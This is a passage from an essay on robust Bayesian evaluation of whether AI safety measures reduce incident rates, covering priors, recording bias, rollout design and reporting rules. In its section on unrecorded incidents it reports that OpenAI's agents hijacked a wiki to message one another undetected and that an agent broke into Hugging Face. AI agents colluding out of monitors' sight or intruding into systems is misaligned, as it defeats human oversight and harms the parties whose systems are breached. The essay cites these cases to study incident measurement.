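With few deployments, such a check rarely detects a wrong prior. A simple version calculates how probable each possible result would be if the expert's prior were right, and gives a warning if the actual result is among the most extreme 2.5% at either end. The overconfident expert's 90% range for the rate ratio is 0.32 to 0.79. With 21 incidents, the check gives a warning for this prior only if at least 13 of them fall in the period with the measure, or if almost none do. If the measure in fact does nothing, the chance of a warning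 is 19%. With 210 incidents, it would be roughly 70%.

The prior can largely determine the conclusion when the check gives no warning. For example, if the 21 incidents split 10 and 11, the check finds nothing wrong, but the overconfident expert's prior gives a probability of 0.987 that the measure cut incidents, compared with 0.58 under the uniform prior. Priors from several such experts would give a narrow range near 0.99, based almost entirely on what the experts believed before seeing the data. Adding a sceptical prior centred on no effect would help, and it requires no expert.

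Conflict with an expert's view of τ is even harder to detect, since three developers reveal so little about it.

### Eliciting a prior when there are no data

Despite these problems, a developer sometimes has to make decisions before any deployment has used the measure, such as which of three filters to install first or how many sessions to monitor. Somebody's judgement will influence these decisions anyway, and elicitation at least puts that judgement in writing, so other people can question it and later compare it with what happened.

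The forecasts for the laboratory trial were poor but still useful. METR describes predictions registered in advance as a very useful reference point, because they showed how surprising the result was. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate of epidemic risk after learning the result, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. Without the earlier forecasts, everyone could easily have said afterwards that they had expected the result.

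In the trial for the rare childhood blood-vessel disease, the experts stated their priors before they saw results from 70 patients with a related condition, so the researchers could separate opinion from evidence. An AI developer could do the same by asking experts about a filter's effect in deployment before showing them its laboratory test results. The developer should ask separately about the baseline incident rate and the rate ratio, since people who are badly wrong about one can be nearly right about the other.

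The analyst can also test the elicited priors on invented data before the real counts arrive, while the experts can still revise them. *Defining consensus opinion to develop randomised controlled trials in rare diseases* did this for a trial in children with a bone disease, using three hypothetical data sets, one that agreed with the experts and two that didn't. For the three developers, the analyst could show the experts what they would conclude from splits of 6 and 15, 10 and 11, and 15 and 6. An expert who sees that their prior would leave them 98.7% sure of a cut after a roughly even split may well decide their range was too narrow and widen it.

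## Which errors remain however wide the set of priors?

A set of priors covers doubts about the measure's effect but not about how the data arose, because the analyst updates every prior in the set with the same likelihood. That likelihood assumes that the three developers recorded the same share of incidents in both periods and that nothing except the measure changed the incident rate. If either assumption is false, collecting more incidents narrows the range of estimates around the wrong value.

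### Incidents that nobody records

The *reporting ratio*, r, is the share of incidents recorded with the measure divided by the share recorded without it. The recorded rate ratio is the true one multiplied by r, so

ρ = recorded rate ratio / r

The three developers' recorded ratio is 0.4. Missing nine incidents out of ten doesn't bias this ratio if the developers miss the same share in both periods, because r is then 1. But if the share of incidents they recorded fell to 60% of its old level, the true ratio is 0.67, and if it fell to 40%, the true ratio is 1, meaning the measure had no effect.

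| Reporting ratio | True rate ratio | Probability of a cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.27 | above 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

These probabilities all use the prior for ρ that originally gave 0.974. Allowing 10% contamination of that prior gave a range of 0.916 to 0.982, which excludes 0.81, the correct probability if r is 0.6. With ten times as many incidents in the same proportions, the bottom of that range rises above 0.999, even if r is 0.4 and the measure is useless.

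A safety measure can raise or lower the reporting ratio r. A filter might stop the blatant incidents that users complain about and miss the subtle ones, which would lower r. A monitor tends to raise r, because it detects incidents as well as preventing them. If a monitor halves the number of incidents but doubles the share that staff notice, the recorded count stays the same and the monitor appears to have no effect.

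Developers can miss even large incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a dormant website for two months in 2026, made about 18,000 posts and used it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this after all the monitoring in place had missed it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) discusses another case from that year, in which Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI revealed five days later that its own models were responsible.

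### Partial identification

If the analyst knows only that r is between 0.3 and 1, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.33. With unlimited incidents, the analyst would learn that the recorded ratio is exactly 0.4, but the range for the true ratio would stay the same. Statisticians call a quantity *partially identified* when even unlimited data would only narrow it to a range of values, called the *identified set*.

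More data can widen the range of probabilities that the measure works. With 21 incidents, the probability of a cut is 0.31 if r is 0.3 and 0.97 if r is 1. With 210 incidents in the same proportions, the probabilities are 0.03 and above 0.999. As incidents accumulate, the analyst grows more confident under either value of r, but in opposite conclusions. If the analyst could rule out values of r below 0.5, the true ratio would be at most 0.8, and enough incidents would establish that there was a cut, though its size could still be anything from 20% to 60%.

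One option is to put a prior on r itself. On the logarithmic scale, the true effect is the recorded effect minus ln r. With a flat prior on ln ρ and a separate normal prior on ln r, the posterior variance of ln ρ is approximately

1/*a* + 1/*b* + σ²

where *a* and *b* are the incidents recorded before and after the change, and σ² is the variance of the prior on ln r. More incidents reduce the first two terms but have no effect on σ².

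Two analysts might disagree about recording. One thinks r is about 0.8, the other about 0.6, and each is 90% sure that their estimate is within a factor of 1.6 of the true value.

| Recorded incidents | Probability of a cut, r about 0.8 | Probability of a cut, r about 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 210 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Unlimited | 0.99 | 0.92 |

If a decision requires 95% confidence, these two analysts will never agree on it. More incidents could settle the earlier disagreement about the measure's effect, because the data in that case were informative about the effect.

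*On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) derives this pattern in general. As data accumulate, they locate the region of possible values, but the prior alone determines how probability is spread within it. *On Bayesian Oracle Properties* (2015) cites an example by Moon and Schorfheide in which the posterior stays uniform over an interval that never shrinks. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that a prior can sometimes identify a parameter in the Bayesian sense that is unidentified in frequentist theory. For the three developers, any such gain in precision would come from the analyst's opinion about recording.

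The alternative is to report the identified set and put no prior on the values inside it. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) offers this to researchers who find such a prior hard to specify or contrary to the purpose of the analysis. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) gives conditions under which the posterior converges to the true identified set. For the three developers, that would be the range from 0.4 to 1.33. This approach is more cautious, but somebody still has to justify the limits of 0.3 and 1. A set of priors on r is a reasonable compromise, as long as readers know it won't narrow as incidents accumulate.

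The best remedy is to measure how often incidents are recorded. Staff could stage 50 incidents in each period and check how many reach the log. If 40 do before the change and 30 do after it, the estimate of r is 0.75, with a 95% interval from about 0.58 to 0.98, and the estimated true ratio is 0.53. Staged incidents may be easier to spot than real ones, but this biases the estimate only if the difference in ease changes between the two periods. The developer has to start staging incidents before installing the measure.

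### Other reasons for a fall

Several other faults multiply the recorded ratio by an unknown factor. One arises when a developer installs a measure in response to an unusually bad period. Suppose a deployment averages five incidents a month and the developer acts only after a month with eight or more. Such months average 8.9 incidents, but the next month averages five even if the measure does nothing, so incidents appear to fall by about 44%.

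Tests can have the same problem. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built its mental health tests around cases where existing models were not yet responding well. A model's answers vary between attempts, so some of those failures may have been due to chance. The same model would probably do somewhat better on a second attempt, and a new model's score benefits from this effect as well as from any real improvement.

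If a model upgrade coincides with the measure, their effects are harder to separate. Suppose the new model alone would have halved incidents. If the two effects multiply, the measure's own ratio is the observed 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. If the new model alone would have cut incidents by 60%, the measure contributed nothing. The before-and-after counts are the same in both cases.

The users may also change. Suppose only coding sessions cause incidents, at a rate of 30 per million coding sessions. If a product becomes popular for casual chat and coding falls from half of all sessions to a fifth, incidents per million sessions fall from 15 to 6, even though coding sessions are as risky as before. The developer could detect this by comparing incident rates for coding sessions alone, but only if its logs record the type of session.

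A changed definition of an incident is easier to fix, because the developers can apply the new definition to the old records if those records contain enough detail. Suppose 6 of the 15 early incidents were near misses, and the developers later decided to count only actual harm. Under the new definition, incidents fell from 9 to 6, a ratio of 0.67.

Developers may also publish only their successes. For example, 13 developers might install a useless measure and each record seven incidents in total, with each incident equally likely to fall before or after the change. If a developer publishes only when at most two of its seven incidents came after the change, about three of the 13 will publish, and together they will report about 16 incidents before and 5 after. This result looks slightly more impressive than the three-developer example, and an analyst who sees only the published results cannot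 distinguish it from a real effect.

An analyst could give each of these factors its own prior, as with r, but the combined uncertainty grows quickly. Suppose four independent factors are each centred on 1 and 90% likely to be within a factor of 1.6. Even if unlimited incidents showed a recorded ratio of exactly 0.4, the 95% interval for the true ratio would run from 0.13 to 1.22. The standard deviation from the uncertainty in these four factors is larger than the standard error from having only 21 incidents.

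### What a better rollout can remove

Developers can avoid many of these problems by changing how they introduce the measure. In a *randomized* rollout, a developer randomly chooses which users get the measure and counts incidents in both groups over the same period. In a *staggered* rollout, developers adopt the measure on different dates, so those still waiting provide a comparison. Drawing lots for the order keeps developers from choosing to adopt the measure just after a bad month.

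| Fault | Staggered rollout in random order | Randomized rollout within a deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption after a bad period | Removed | Removed |
| Model upgrade at the same time | Removed if all developers upgrade together | Removed |
| Change in users | Removed if it affects all developers alike | Removed |
| Changed definition | Removed if all developers change it together | Removed if both groups have the same definition |
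| Measure changes what gets recorded | Remains | Remains |
| Only successes published | Remains | Remains |

A staggered rollout across three developers is weak evidence because they can adopt the measure in only six possible orders. If each developer's incidents dropped at a different time for unrelated reasons, a random order of adoption would match the order of the drops one time in six.

Randomizing within a deployment gives much stronger evidence, because each group can contain thousands of users. The developer should usually randomize by user rather than by session, since an attacker whom the filter blocks in one session could open another. Randomizing also leaves some people without a measure that the developer expects to help them, though this would happen anyway if the developer could not install it everywhere at once.

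Randomization makes the groups alike except for the measure, so it can't remove differences that the measure itself causes, including a monitor's effect on which incidents get recorded. Staging incidents in both groups, or using reviewers who don't know which group a session came from, would help with this recording problem. To deal with selective publication, developers would have to commit, before they start, to publishing their results.

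### What public data allow

Outsiders usually have to work with public incident databases, which lack exposure figures. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) identifies self-driving cars as the one area of AI that largely avoids this problem, because companies and regulators can count both crashes and miles. In medicine, there are at least three possible units of exposure: each output of the AI system, each decision it assists, or each patient visit in which it plays a part. The choice of unit affects the result. If conversations contain twice as many messages after a safety measure, a 20% fall in incidents per conversation is a 60% fall per message.

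*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Mengesha and colleagues, is an attempt to draw conclusions from such data. The analyst first writes a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. They then estimate total harm and total exposure separately in two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

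1. Direct measurement, such as a registry of vehicle crashes.
2. An estimate that combines several partial sources.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. Abstention, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

For example, the trend is "Mitigating" if exposure rises while harm per unit of exposure falls, and "Escalating" if both rise. Trends that the analyst can't reliably tell apart are "Unclassifiable".

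The main case study is about how many conversations in the United States involved an AI system encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Incident databases were of little use for this. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harms in those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all the increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and one about a large collection of harmful chatbot personas.

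Mengesha and colleagues therefore combined partial sources. They estimated that exposure, the number of relevant conversations, rose by a factor of 3, from 4 million to 12 million. Harm, the number of those conversations with a harmful response, rose by a factor of 1.7, from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm per conversation therefore fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level. They assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. With those allowances, the classifier gave 58.6% to Mitigating, 31.6% to Unclassifiable and 9.8% to Escalating.

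The 0.56 is much weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by an assumed share of bad responses, so the number of conversations cancels when they divide by exposure. That leaves only the average share, which was 60% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. Those shares come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that they do not represent error rates in ordinary use. The 0.56 therefore mostly restates one developer's own test scores and extends them to every chatbot in the country.

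The framework also assumes that biases are stable and so cancel between periods, which for recorded incidents means that r is 1. This is doubtful for self-harm, because several deaths and lawsuits were widely covered during the period, which probably made people more likely to report such cases.

The option to abstain is the framework's most useful feature for evaluating safety measures. In two further case studies, on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, Mengesha and colleagues concluded that they couldn't classify the trend. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and most failed attempts go unreported. A robust Bayesian analysis whose priors reflected the real uncertainty about recording and exposure would probably reach the same conclusion, because its range would be too wide to support any claim.

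### Reporting rules in California and the EU

Mandatory reports could eventually provide better data. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed later that year with SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models.

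Under SB 53, whose text is on the legal site Counsel Stack, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The reporting form has to include four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

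The law doesn't require reports to include an exposure figure or a list of the safety measures in force, so an analyst with every report still couldn't calculate an incident rate or compare deployments with and without a particular measure. A short description may also omit the type of failure, and coarse failure records can make even a conservative analysis too optimistic.

Outsiders won't see the individual reports anyway, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary with anonymized and aggregated information. This hides the variation between developers, which is essential for estimating heterogeneity. A summary that gave 15 incidents one year and 6 the next would fit either of these histories:

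| Developer | Incidents, first history | Incidents, second history |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8, then 3 | 12, then 1 |
| B | 5, then 2 | 2, then 3 |
| C | 2, then 1 | 1, then 2 |
| Total | 15, then 6 | 15, then 6 |

In the first history, incidents fell at all three developers. In the second, they fell sharply at one and rose at the other two, so a fourth developer would have much less reason to expect a benefit.

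One of the two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their providers must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments in July 2026 postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules to 2 August 2028. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) doesn't list the incident-reporting article among the postponed provisions, but it does list the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so this duty will probably produce few reports before December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) had told providers to prepare for August 2026.

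The second duty is already in force and applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, specifies what its signatories will report, including the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and a root-cause analysis that covers any safety measures that failed or were circumvented. They also report related patterns, such as data on near misses. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

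These reports would be more useful to an analyst than California's because they name the measures that failed. But they contain no exposure figure, and they describe measures only where something went wrong. If ten reports mention a particular filter, the filter could be bad, or nearly every developer could be using it.

The share of incidents that developers report could also change under the rules. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, but that developers may not have to report future incidents. The Next Web points out that there is no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in unintended ways without causing measurable harm. It also notes that the duties begin only when a model goes on the market, while OpenAI attributed the break-in mainly to an unreleased model.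 If developers do more of their risky work with unreleased models, reported incidents could fall while actual incidents rise.

In September 2026, a month after it gained the power to fine providers such as OpenAI, the Commission confirmed that the company had filed a report about the wiki. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The answers could supply the counts and measures an analyst needs if the Commission published them and also obtained exposure figures.

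### One developer's published figure

Developers already hold much of this information, but they publish little of it. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that responses falling short of its standards in conversations about self-harm and suicide had become 65% less frequent in actual use. This is a recorded rate ratio of 0.35. The same announcement gives results from an automated test and from clinicians who rated the responses, which lead to very different ratios:

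| Area | Actual use | Automated test | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.58 |

Part of the difference arises because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the first two columns show changes from the previous version of GPT-5. The conversations also differed, since the automated test and the clinicians' ratings both used challenging cases. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. All nine ratios are below 1, which is some evidence of a real improvement, but its estimated size depends heavily on what OpenAI measured and how.

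An outsider who wanted to estimate the effect in actual use would need at least the following:

| What the analysis needs | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Number of conversations checked and number of bad responses, before and after | The percentage reduction only |
| Dates of both periods | The release date of the earlier model version |
| Share of relevant conversations the detector finds, and share of its flags that are correct, in each period | A general explanation of the trade-off between the two |
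| Definition of a bad response in each period | A warning that later measurements may not be comparable |
| Mix of users and conversations in each period | One estimate of how common such conversations are |
| Date and separate effect of every other change | A list of other changes, without separate effects |
| Results for similar users who kept the old version | None |

The missing counts alone prevent a Bayesian analysis, because there is no likelihood without them. If the 65% reduction came from 20 bad responses before and 7 after, with equal exposure, the 95% interval for the ratio of after to before would run from about 0.15 to 0.83. With 2,000 and 700, it would run from about 0.32 to 0.38.

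Even with the counts, the effect of the new model would remain uncertain, because OpenAI observed the reduction while rolling out additional safeguards along with the model. It had also expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. The 65% could be a fair estimate of the combined effect of all these changes, but another company that wanted to copy only the training would learn little from it.

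The detector is another source of error. OpenAI estimates that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector finds 80% of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. Only 29% of the messages it flags would then contain such signs. If OpenAI adjusted its detector between the two periods, the measured rate of bad responses could change considerably even if the model's behaviour did not.

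OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% after another update. This newer figure is even harder to use because the announcement doesn't give the starting rate. If safe responses rose from 60% to 90%, unsafe responses fell by three-quarters, a ratio of 0.25. If safe responses rose from 20% to 30%, unsafe responses fell by only an eighth, a ratio of 0.875.

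## How should the range be reported and used in a decision?

Suppose a developer reports a probability between 0.73 and 0.97 that a measure cuts incidents. The range helps readers only if they accept the set of priors behind it. The lower end is too high if the set omits every serious doubter's prior, and needlessly low if it includes pessimistic priors that nobody would defend. Drug trials have the same difficulty, because the company that pays for a trial, the doctors who run it and the regulator who judges it start with different opinions.

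### Sceptical and enthusiastic priors

*Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994) proposed two ready-made priors to mark the limits of reasonable opinion. Both are normal distributions with the same width, which depends on the effect that the trial's designers hoped to detect. The *sceptical prior* is centred on no effect and gives a small probability, say 5%, that the true effect is at least as large as the designers hoped. The *enthusiastic prior* is centred on the hoped-for effect and gives the same small probability that the treatment is harmful.

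If a trial seems to show a benefit, what matters is whether it would persuade a sceptic, and if it seems to show none, whether it would persuade an enthusiast. Spiegelhalter (2004), in *Incorporating Bayesian Ideas into Health-Care Evaluation*, describes this as stopping a trial once it has convinced a reasonable adversary. We can test a claim that a safety measure works in the same way, by checking the lowest posterior probability that it works across a set of priors.

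In the 1990s, the committee monitoring a British trial of CHART, an intensive radiotherapy for lung cancer, used a sceptical prior in this way. The table gives the estimated death rate with CHART divided by the rate with standard treatment.

| Year | Deaths so far | Ratio from the data alone | Ratio with the sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 78 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 1993 | 192 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
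| 1994 | 275 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 1995 | 379 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 1996 | 444 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

In 1993 the p-value was 0.001, but the committee recommended continuing the trial. The early data greatly exaggerated the benefit, and the sceptic's first estimate was much closer to the final result. This is only one trial, but a developer who checks the counts every week and announces success when they look best also risks exaggerating the benefit.

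A decision to drop something should be checked against an enthusiastic prior. In a trial of misonidazole, a drug meant to strengthen radiotherapy, doctors found more nerve damage than they had expected. Spiegelhalter and colleagues calculated that even an enthusiast should have given only a 1.6% probability to a benefit large enough to justify the side effects.

For the three developers, a suitable sceptical prior for the average log rate ratio is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. It puts 95% of its probability on ratios between 0.38 and 2.7, and gives a 5% chance that the measure prevents more than 56% of incidents. It carries about as much weight as 16 imaginary incidents, eight in each period.

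To combine this prior with the data, let W be the sum of the three developers' weights and −m their weighted average log rate ratio. For a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the probability that the average effect is a cut is

Φ(Wm / √(W + 1/σ²))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. At τ = 0.5, W is 3.04, m is 0.90 and 1/σ² is 4, which gives Φ(1.03), or 0.85.

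| τ | Flat prior | Sceptical prior | Enthusiastic prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

The range of 0.73 to 0.97 comes from a set containing the sceptical prior, the flat prior and every zero-centred normal prior between them, with τ anywhere from 0 to 1. The set leaves out the enthusiastic prior because the claim is favourable to the measure. Including it would raise the upper end to 0.99 and leave the lower end unchanged. Someone who wanted to drop the measure would have to include it.

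### A reason for each limit

According to *Bayesian methods in HTA*, a British review of methods for evaluating health technology, nobody should take a prior seriously unless the evidence behind it is explicit. A report that uses a set of priors should therefore state the evidence for each limit of the set.

The width of the sceptical prior depends on the effect the developers hoped for. A standard deviation of 0.5 suits developers who hoped to remove a little over half of incidents. Spiegelhalter and colleagues warn that this method fails if the hoped-for effect is unrealistically large. If overconfident developers said they expected a 90% cut, the standard deviation would be 1.4 and the lower probability would rise from 0.73 to 0.84, making the test easier to pass.

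Much stronger scepticism can also be reasonable. *Bayesian adaptive trial designs for evaluating low-risk programmatic changes for quality improvement* (2026) concerns small changes to health services, which seldom have large effects. The milder of its two sceptical priors puts 95% of its probability on odds ratios between 0.82 and 1.22. Applied to the rate ratio, that prior would carry as much weight as about 390 incidents, and the probability of a cut would be only 0.65 even at τ = 0. An analyst could defend this prior for a minor change to a chatbot's instructions, but would need evidence that similar filters had achieved very little before using it for a filter that blocks a specific kind of output.

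Analysts should also justify the limits they set on τ. Setting τ to 0 is the assumption most favourable to the measure. An upper limit of 1 is high by medical standards, but the uneven results of the warning for AI agents suggest that τ could be larger. An analyst who stops at 1 should explain why these deployments are more alike than the models given that warning.

Analysts should also fix the set of priors before they see the counts. Röver and colleagues point out that this helps avoid the suspicion that somebody adjusted the priors afterwards. Spiegelhalter quotes the statistician David Cox, who was surprised to read that analysts must choose priors before seeing the data, since "prior" refers to what the other evidence supports, not to timing. Cox is right that the mathematics doesn't require this order, but he also saw considerable dangers in choosing priors afterwards, and readers can't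 check what an analyst would have believed without the data. An analyst who later finds a good reason to change the set can report both ranges.

The standard for a decision can reasonably change when a measure turns out to have smaller drawbacks than expected. After CHART proved less toxic and less inconvenient than doctors had feared, the monitoring committee roughly halved the improvement it required. A developer could similarly accept a smaller reduction in incidents from a filter that annoys users less than expected, as long as it lowers the standard because of the reduced annoyance and not because of the incident counts.

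### What the FDA and the reporting guidelines ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) is a useful model for AI developers, although it applies only to drug trials and is not binding even there.

The draft asks companies to specify and justify the whole prior in the trial protocol. If the prior draws on earlier studies, the company should review all the relevant evidence, including any that supports scepticism, and explain how it avoided selecting only the favourable studies. The draft also suggests that sceptical priors would be natural after a series of failures with closely related drugs, though companies have not usually used them. A sceptical prior would be similarly natural for an AI developer whose last four filters disappointed.

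The company should also state in advance what counts as success, usually in the form

P(effect > *a*) > *c*

where *a* is the smallest worthwhile effect and *c* the required probability. The choice of *a* can matter a great deal. For the three developers, the probability of any average cut is between 0.73 and 0.97, but the probability of an average cut of at least 30% is only between 0.41 and 0.88.

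The FDA wants companies to plan "a range of alternative reasonable choices" for the prior for sensitivity analysis and report how the conclusions change. A company could comply by trying a few similar priors by hand, which is less demanding than finding the lowest and highest probability across a stated set of priors.

The draft is stronger on simulations, which show before a trial how often the trial's analysis would be misleading. It distinguishes the *analysis prior*, which the company will use on the real data, from the *design prior*, which generates the true effects in the simulation. The two should sometimes differ, so that the company learns what happens when its assumptions are wrong. The simulations should include pessimistic cases and the case where the treatment does nothing.

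The three developers could do a rough version of this calculation before counting any incidents. Suppose they will claim success only if every prior in the set gives a probability of at least 0.90. If the standard errors stay as they are, the average observed ratio would have to be 0.16 or lower. Even if the measure halves incidents on average, with τ at 0.5, three deployments of this size would produce a ratio that low only about 3% of the time.

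An easier rule would more often pass measures that have no effect on average. If the developers used only the flat prior with τ = 0, a measure that did nothing anywhere would pass the same threshold 10% of the time. If the measure had no effect on average but τ was actually 1, it would pass 22% of the time.

The FDA lets companies calibrate the success criterion in some trials to keep such errors below a fixed rate, and interpret the posterior probability directly in others. *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, a commentary on the draft, criticizes the draft for not explaining when companies should prefer calibration. I see no need for AI developers to choose, since they can report the range and the error rates together.

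*A tutorial on the what, why, and how of Bayesian analysis* gives a seven-item checklist for reporting Bayesian analyses, ROBUST, which includes whether the researchers specified the prior, justified it and tested other priors. In the longer *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines*, Kruschke (2021) also asks whether the decision changes under different priors. This is more useful than knowing whether the probability changes, because a fall from 0.97 to 0.91 may not affect the decision. Kruschke also asks researchers to explain any losses they assigned to wrong decisions, and to post their data, along with code that runs on other computers. Readers who disagree with the set of priors can then rerun the analysis with their own.

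Researchers often ignore such advice. One review that Kruschke cites found that 88% of 99 articles included no sensitivity analysis of the prior. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* (2026) found such an analysis in only 11 of 37 studies. In that review, 27 studies gave a reason for their prior but only 21 stated its values, so at least six justified a prior that readers could not reconstruct. *Bayesian analysis in confirmatory clinical trials* (2026) reports some progress in larger trials. It found that 14% described their priors unclearly, while an earlier review found that 33% gave no information about them.

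### How sceptical would a reader have to be?

A reader who rejects every limit the analyst chose can still use *reverse-Bayes analysis*, which starts from a conclusion and works out which priors would lead to it. In *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021) trace the idea to a 1950 book by I. J. Good, who also proposed using sets of priors.

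One of their examples is RECOVERY, a large trial in which steroids reduced deaths from COVID-19, with an odds ratio of 0.59. They calculated how narrow a prior centred on no effect would have to be for its 95% posterior interval to just reach no effect. It would have to put 95% of its probability on odds ratios between 0.84 and 1.19. Anyone with good reason to think that steroids could not reduce the odds of death by more than about 16% could remain unconvinced, but everyone less sceptical should accept the result. For the CHART lung trial, the corresponding range was 0.86 to 1.14, which Spiegelhalter considered too sceptical to be reasonable.

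For the three developers, suppose the required probability is 0.90, which corresponds to Φ(1.28). At τ = 0.5, Wm is 2.745, and the equation to solve is

2.745 / √(3.036 + 1/σ²) = 1.28

The solution is σ = 0.80. Every zero-centred prior narrower than that gives a probability below 0.90.

| τ | Probability stays below 0.90 if σ is under | 95% prior range for the rate ratio at that σ |
|---|---|---|
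| 0 | 0.45 | 0.42 to 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.21 to 4.8 |
| 1 | any value | even a flat prior gives only 0.88 |

At τ = 0.5, a reader who starts from no effect can reach 0.90 only if they considered nearly fivefold increases and decreases plausible before seeing the data. Few engineers would expect an output filter to multiply incidents by four, so most sceptics can reasonably stay below 0.90 after seeing these counts. A sceptic about RECOVERY, by contrast, would have to believe very firmly that steroids do little to stay below 0.90.

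Some statisticians object that reversing Bayes' rule allows cheating, because an analyst can choose the prior that produces the answer they want. Held and colleagues reply that the method doesn't inevitably lead to this. Their defence works if the analyst publishes the threshold and lets readers decide which side of it their own prior falls on, but not if a developer calculates which prior would give 0.90 and then claims to have held it from the start.

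### A model report

The three developers could report their result like this:

> Developers A, B and C each added the measure to one deployment. Between the one million sessions before the change and the one million after, recorded incidents fell from 8 to 3 at A, from 5 to 2 at B and from 2 to 1 at C. The probability that the measure reduces incidents on average across similar developers is between 0.73 and 0.97, depending on the prior. The set of priors was fixed before the incidents were counted. It includes every normal prior for the average log rate ratio with mean 0 and standard deviation of at least 0.5, and every heterogeneity τ from 0 to 1. A flat prior with τ = 0 gives 0.97, and a sceptical prior (standard deviation 0.5) with τ = 1 gives 0.73. Nobody tested whether recording stayed equally complete, whether anything else changed at the same time, or whether incidents were independent.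 If the share of incidents recorded fell to 40% of its earlier level, a measure with no effect would produce about these counts.

The report should give the observed counts first, without applying any priors, so that a reader who rejects the set of priors can still use the data. Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend this separation, with the results in one section and the Bayesian analysis in another on interpretation.

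Naming the prior behind each end of the range shows readers what they would have to dispute. Someone who thinks 0.73 is too low has to argue that the sceptic's prior is unreasonable or that the developers are more alike than τ = 1 implies.

### Deciding with a range

Whether a wide range is a problem depends on what the measure costs and where the developers want to use it. The range of 0.73 to 0.97 concerns the average effect, but whether to keep the measure depends on its effect at A, B and C, and whether to extend it depends on its effect at a fourth developer.

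Suppose that lower incident rates at the existing three developers are worth 100 units, and that a lower rate at a fourth, whose product is as large as the other three combined, is worth another 100. The measure takes 80 units to run at the existing three and 80 more at the fourth. Dropping it is worth 0, and keeping it is worth 100 times the probability that it lowers incident rates at the existing three, minus 80. Extending it means keeping it at those three and adding the fourth.

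| Prior | τ | Cut at existing three | Cut at fourth developer | Value of keeping | Value of extending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 17 | 34 |
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 17 | 25 |
| Flat | 1 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 16 | 12 |
| Sceptical | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 11 | 23 |
| Sceptical | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 12 | 5 |
| Sceptical | 1 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 12 | −8 |

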